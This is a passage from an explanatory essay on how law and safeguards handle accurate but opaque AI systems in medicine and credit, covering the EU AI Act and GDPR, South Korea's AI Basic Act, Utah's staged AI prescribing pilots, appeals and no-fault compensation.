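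It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a different chapter of the Act, and the general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment, describes a delay to the high-risk obligations of 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for products. On that description, a rejected borrower could argue that she already has the right to an explanation. But if the delay also covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the right would not apply to any system until December 2027. For now, she has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

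### South Korea's test of technical feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to excusing a system that nobody can explain. For what the Act calls high-impact AI, which includes medical devices and software for deciding on loans, companies must make and carry out a plan to explain the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. The Act also states a general principle that the people affected should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

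This excuse depends on whether explanation is impossible, not on how beneficial the system is, so an inaccurate black box could qualify as easily as an accurate one. If feasibility is judged by the model a company chose, then choosing a more opaque model reduces its duty to explain, and companies gain from opacity much as they do in Lambin and Raizonville's theory of audits. If feasibility is judged by any good model for the task, a lender could rarely claim the excuse, because readable models of credit data are often almost as accurate as opaque ones, but a developer of brain-scan software often could. The second reading fits the evidence on accuracy much better, but the wording does not clearly require it. In the EU, by contrast, the CJEU has ruled out complexity as an excuse under the GDPR.

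### One stroke system under two legal orders

The opaque but accurate stroke system that the English juries considered shows how far these rules differ in practice. Suppose a hospital wants to use it on patients' brain scans in December 2026, with a doctor making the final diagnosis.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Yes, as a medical device | Yes, as a medical device |
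| Main evidence | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device already on sale | Safety and clinical performance |
| Explanation for the doctor | Instructions and limits of use; the model's logic only as good practice | Instructions and limits of use; from August 2028, enough to interpret the output |
| Explanation for the patient | No general federal right to one | Only if the decision counts as solely automated, or the system falls under Annex III |

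In the United States, the system's opacity makes almost no difference. Software that analyses scans can never qualify for the exemption, and the FDA lists a program that distinguishes the two main types of stroke as an example of a device. A fully interpretable stroke system would need the same review, and if it were less accurate, its transparency probably would not make up for that.

In the EU, the patient's rights depend on what the doctor does with the output. If she looks at the scan herself and sometimes disagrees with the system, the decision is not solely automated and the patient has no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. But in a hospital with no stroke specialist at night, an emergency doctor might follow the system every time. A patient could then argue, by analogy with the SCHUFA case, that the output was the real decision. That case was about credit, so a court might not extend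 it to medicine.

If a court did so, the hospital would have a bigger problem than the missing explanation, because the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who cannot speak after a stroke cannot consent. The hospital's safest course is therefore to ensure that its doctors really exercise their own judgement.

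Article 86 of the AI Act would not usually help the patient either, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and a diagnostic device is high-risk as a product. If the hospital also used the software to decide which emergency patients to see first, it could count as a triage system, which Annex III does cover. Once the article applies, someone harmed by waiting too long could demand an explanation of the software's role in that decision, but a patient given a wrong diagnosis by the same software could not.

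US and EU law differ more over a program that predicts a second stroke within five years from facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA describes a similar program that predicts future heart and circulation problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if doctors can review the basis for its predictions. It would enforce them if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or used genetic data with no established relevance. An American developer can therefore avoid a review by making the program easy for doctors to check. In the EU, software that predicts disease in individual patients is generally a medical device whether or not doctors can follow it, so the developer of a readable model must still show that it works.

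## Safeguards proposed for useful systems that stay opaque

Neither American nor European law stops a hospital from using an accurate stroke system that nobody can fully explain. Safeguards may restore some of what is lost to opacity, such as the chance to notice an error or to hold someone responsible for it. Some safeguards make the system, or the decision based on it, easier to understand, while others make someone accountable for what the system does without making it less opaque.

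### Explanations that only approximate the system

Critics object that post hoc explanations do not accurately reflect the systems they describe. Hatherley and colleagues report some of the most damaging evidence against these explanations before responding to it. In one study, explanation methods gave reassuring explanations of untrained models, which had learned nothing to explain. In another, people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were genuine.

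Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. Passengers can use an underground railway map to see where to change trains, although it distorts the distances.

Part of their case concerns what they call functional understanding. In an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this knows something true about the system, even if she cannot say how it calculates its output. Developers can also test an explanation by comparing the user's predictions with what the model does. The misleading income target that a bank might take from LIME would fail this test.

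Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. That gain would matter in any hospital, but the average gain across many experiments is far smaller, and Hatherley and colleagues call for more research into when explanations help. Explanations can improve the joint accuracy of doctors and AI, but a hospital would still have to test whether its own explanations do.

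Several proposed safeguards aim to stop doctors from relying too heavily on explanations. Software could make a doctor wait 30 seconds, or record her own judgement, before it shows her the AI's recommendation. It could also show several explanations instead of one. Recording the doctor's judgement first also lets the hospital see how often she and the system disagree and which of them turns out to be right.

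Doctors can also combine a post hoc explanation with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call an institutional explanation, which covers why the designers built the system as they did, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with the doctors who use it. An institutional explanation contributes more to accountability than to intelligibility because it identifies people and choices that an investigator can question.

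Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that a good justification may not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects an upgrade, citing a lack of money. The shortage is real, but she is worried about how the change would affect her own role and would refuse even if the money appeared. An unfaithful explanation could mislead a borrower or patient in the same way, by naming an acceptable reason that had no effect on the result.

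### Learning from the opaque system

People may also be able to learn what an opaque system has discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with a chess program that had taught itself to play better than any human. They looked for ideas in the program that human players did not already use:

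1. AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. The researchers compared the sequences it chose with weaker ones it had considered.
2. Inside the program's neural network, each chess position corresponds to a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers searched for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the chosen sequence a score at least as high as the weaker one at each step, so that *v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(weaker). They favoured solutions that used few of the numbers, and treated each solution as a candidate concept.
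3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concepts that helped it find the right move in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

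Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group of players who studied other positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The method also produces no written description of a concept. The grandmasters learned from examples, so they may be unable to explain the concept to anyone else.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that doctors could learn the rationale behind a diagnostic system more accurate than they are. This would be harder in medicine than in chess, because a doctor cannot check a new idea as easily as a chess player can. The teaching test in step 3 shows only that another network can learn to copy the first. The type of X-ray machine, which the Mount Sinai network learned to recognise, would probably pass that test easily. Researchers would have to test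 any new medical concept on patients. If it held up and they could put it into words, it would become ordinary medical knowledge, and doctors could explain decisions based on it with or without the AI. That would take years, so it does little for a patient who faces an opaque system today.

Developers can also use a black box to build a simpler model that replaces it. Hatherley and colleagues mention attempts to match the performance of black boxes with decision trees. One way is to run the black box on many cases and train a tree to reproduce its outputs. The tree then makes the decisions itself, so anyone who reads it can see exactly how it reached them, but it may be less accurate than the black box. If the black box is right in 92% of yes-or-no cases and the tree gives a different answer in 5%, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 97%. It is likely to be near 87% if the black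 box is usually right when they differ.

Selbæk and Hammer found that copying a black box one feature at a time may gain nothing over an additive model. The black box may be more useful for showing that the additive model is missing something. If the black box clearly performs better, the developer can look for what is missing, perhaps an interaction between a drug and kidney function, and add it as a readable term. The final system is then fully intelligible, but this method works only where a simple model can express the pattern the black box uses, which is unlikely for brain scans.

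### Limiting what doctors may use the system for

Chan thinks doctors should not ordinarily rely on a black box but allows two exceptions. One is for patients whose outlook is so poor that they would lose little if nobody could explain the recommendation. Such a patient would have to consent, and Chan suggests conditions like those for experimental treatments. The exception is reasonable when ordinary medicine has failed. But these patients are often unusual, and a system's test results may be least informative about unusual patients.

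The other exception is for advice that a doctor can confirm independently. Chan compares this to a spellchecker, which points out mistakes that a writer may have missed but can recognize once she sees them. Likewise, a doctor would form her own view before consulting the system. If it suggested a disease she had not considered, she could check the suggestion against her experience, clinical studies and the facts about the patient. If she could not confirm the suggestion, she should not act on it.

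Under the confirmation rule, the doctor acts on reasons she can give the patient, so the decision is intelligible even though the system is not. The rule also leaves her clearly accountable. How much accuracy is lost compared with always following the system depends on how many of its corrections she can confirm. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the doctor alone would be right about 850 and the system about 950. They disagree about 180 patients, and the system is right about 140 of these and the doctor about 40. If the doctor can confirm half of the 140 corrections and never accepts a wrong one, she ends up right about 920 patients. She would be right about 950 if she always followed the system, and to match that under Chan's rule she would have to confirm 100 of the 140 corrections.

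Chan recognises that doctors may be biased towards agreeing with an accurate system, which would make their confirmation less valuable. He suggests that novices, who are probably the most susceptible, might avoid medical AI until they have more experience. But novices also make more mistakes, so their patients may gain most from an accurate system. An emergency doctor with no stroke specialist on duty is in this position. Neither exception clearly allows her to rely on the system's diagnosis unless she can see the bleed on the scan once the system points it out.

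### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescribing

Regulators can also let a system act alone after it has performed well under supervision. On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give basic health information and upload photographs of their face. They then check in every week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

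1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The state's account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some ways. Two independent physicians approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to later review only after the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time and no patient ineligible for treatment by the AI has been let through. Reviews in the final stage are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe adverse event or critical failure sends the system back to full physician review.

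The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and cannot prescribe pills. Fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Nobody has to understand how the system reads a photograph to know that its prescription will be one of a few low-risk treatments. The list offers less protection if the system mistakes another skin condition for acne, because every treatment on it may then be wrong.

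Staged review detects common faults much better than rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error with one patient in 200, reviewers would have a 61% chance of seeing no such error among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none among 500. Sampling is also better at finding repeated faults than at protecting individual patients. With a 10% sample, a single faulty prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. If the same fault affects 30 patients, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of their prescriptions, though the physician still has to recognise the problem.

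Reviewers can also miss differences between groups if they look only at overall numbers. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included very few for some kinds of drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications.

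Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect test. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but a physician who sees a recommendation first may go along with it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review.

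Utah's rules make people accountable without making the AI understandable. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must either have insurance for harm caused by the AI or be able to pay for that harm itself. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

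Critics of the Doctronic pilot doubted that such arrangements were enough. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability, and supported the state medical board's call to suspend the pilot. Nolla's agreement bans disclaimers, which addresses part of this objection. But once the AI prescribes by itself, the physician named on the prescription may be held responsible for a decision she never saw. The medical board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the state office to discuss proposed pilots.

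Acne suits staged oversight because mistakes usually show up within weeks and patients can stop the treatment. In cancer screening, a missed tumour may not come to light for two years, so a doctor reviewing the decision the next day could find only the mistakes she could see herself. A review the following week may come too late for a patient refused dialysis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts this limit and is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

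### Second opinions and appeals

A patient can get a second opinion without knowing how the first doctor reached the diagnosis. Chan recommends that a doctor who disagrees with the AI likewise consult a colleague, partly to reduce her own bias. The colleague should form a view before seeing the AI's output, since otherwise she may only repeat it.

A doctor's second opinion gives the patient reasons she can question, but they are the doctor's reasons, not the system's. It also works badly as a veto. In the example of 1,000 patients, the system was right in 140 of the 180 disagreements, so always following the doctor would reduce the number of correct diagnoses from 950 to 850. When the two disagree, it is better to order another test, if there is time.

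An appeal goes further than a second opinion because the person who hears it can change the decision. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many solely automated decisions. In Utah's pilots, patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and Nolla's patients can speak to a physician for free at any hour. Utah also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to people.

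An appeal is most useful when the person hearing it can consider facts that the system lacked. A loan officer can see that an unpaid bill belongs to someone else and reverse the refusal without knowing how much the bill counted. If the reviewer has only the system's score, she has little basis for disagreeing with it, and the appeal may become a formality. Appeals are harder still when a treatment is scarce. A reviewer who gives one patient a dialysis place takes it from another, so she needs a standard for comparing them that she can state. If she has one, the hospital has to explain why it did not use that standard from the start.

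### Compensation without proof of fault

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that someone was careless. This can be very difficult if an opaque system made the mistake, because the doctor may have followed reasonable advice and the developer may have tested the system properly. Patients in Utah's pilots are left with these ordinary claims. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah law also lists restitution to users among the terms of the state's agreements with AI companies.

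A no-fault scheme would pay injured patients without determining who was careless. The United States has done this for certain vaccine injuries since 1988, funding the payments with a tax on each dose. If an AI system were used on 100,000 patients a year and seriously harmed 50 of them, and the average payment were $100,000, a charge of $50 per patient would cover the payments. A system that prevented many more injuries than it caused could easily be worth that cost.

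Under such a scheme, the patient would not have to show how the model went wrong, but she would still have to show that its error harmed her, which is often hard if she was already ill. A flat charge would also give a careless developer no reason to improve, so the charge should rise with the number of injuries. Money is a poor remedy for someone who is refused a job or a transplant, since she may never learn that the system made a mistake.

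### Letting the patient choose

When a doctor and an AI system disagree, Chan suggests that the doctor could tell the patient about the disagreement, answer her questions, explain that the system is partly opaque and let her decide. A hospital could also let patients choose in advance between an opaque system and a more transparent one, as Nussberger and colleagues imagine. Patients would need to know how often each system is wrong for people like them, but not how either works.

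A patient's choice to accept an opaque system requires a real alternative, enough time and the ability to decide. A person who cannot speak after a stroke has none of these. A choice about how to rank patients for a scarce treatment cannot be left to one of them. Hospitals may also use consent to pass responsibility to the patient. Utah's ban on disclaimers would be useful here too, because a patient who accepts an opaque system has not agreed that nobody should be responsible for its mistakes.

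### Which safeguards provide only accountability

The safeguards differ in which half of explicability they serve.

| Safeguard | Intelligibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | Partial, if it predicts the system's behaviour | Little by itself |
| Institutional explanation | How people designed and tested the system | Identifies whom to question |
| Teaching experts new concepts | Possible, as general knowledge | None |
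| Simple model that replaces the black box | Full | None by itself |
| Advice a doctor can confirm | The decision, but not the system | The doctor |
| Staged oversight with a named physician | None | The physician and the company |
| Second opinion | The second doctor's reasons only | Little |
| Appeal to a person | None required | Someone who can change the decision |
| No-fault compensation | None | Someone who pays |
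| Patient's choice | None required | None |

Staged oversight, appeals and compensation can all provide accountability for a completely opaque system, but in different ways. Compensation requires the least of developers, who can pay every claim without finding out why the system failed. An appeal can correct the decision about one person, though the same fault may continue to affect people who do not appeal. Staged oversight can stop the system for everyone if someone recognises the fault and has the authority to act.

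Naming a physician as responsible for a system's prescriptions adds little if she cannot influence what the system does. She can fairly answer for them if she sees its error rates, can refuse to let it treat certain patients, and can suspend it when something goes wrong. Without those powers, a patient knows whom to sue, but preventing the next mistake is up to people at the company.
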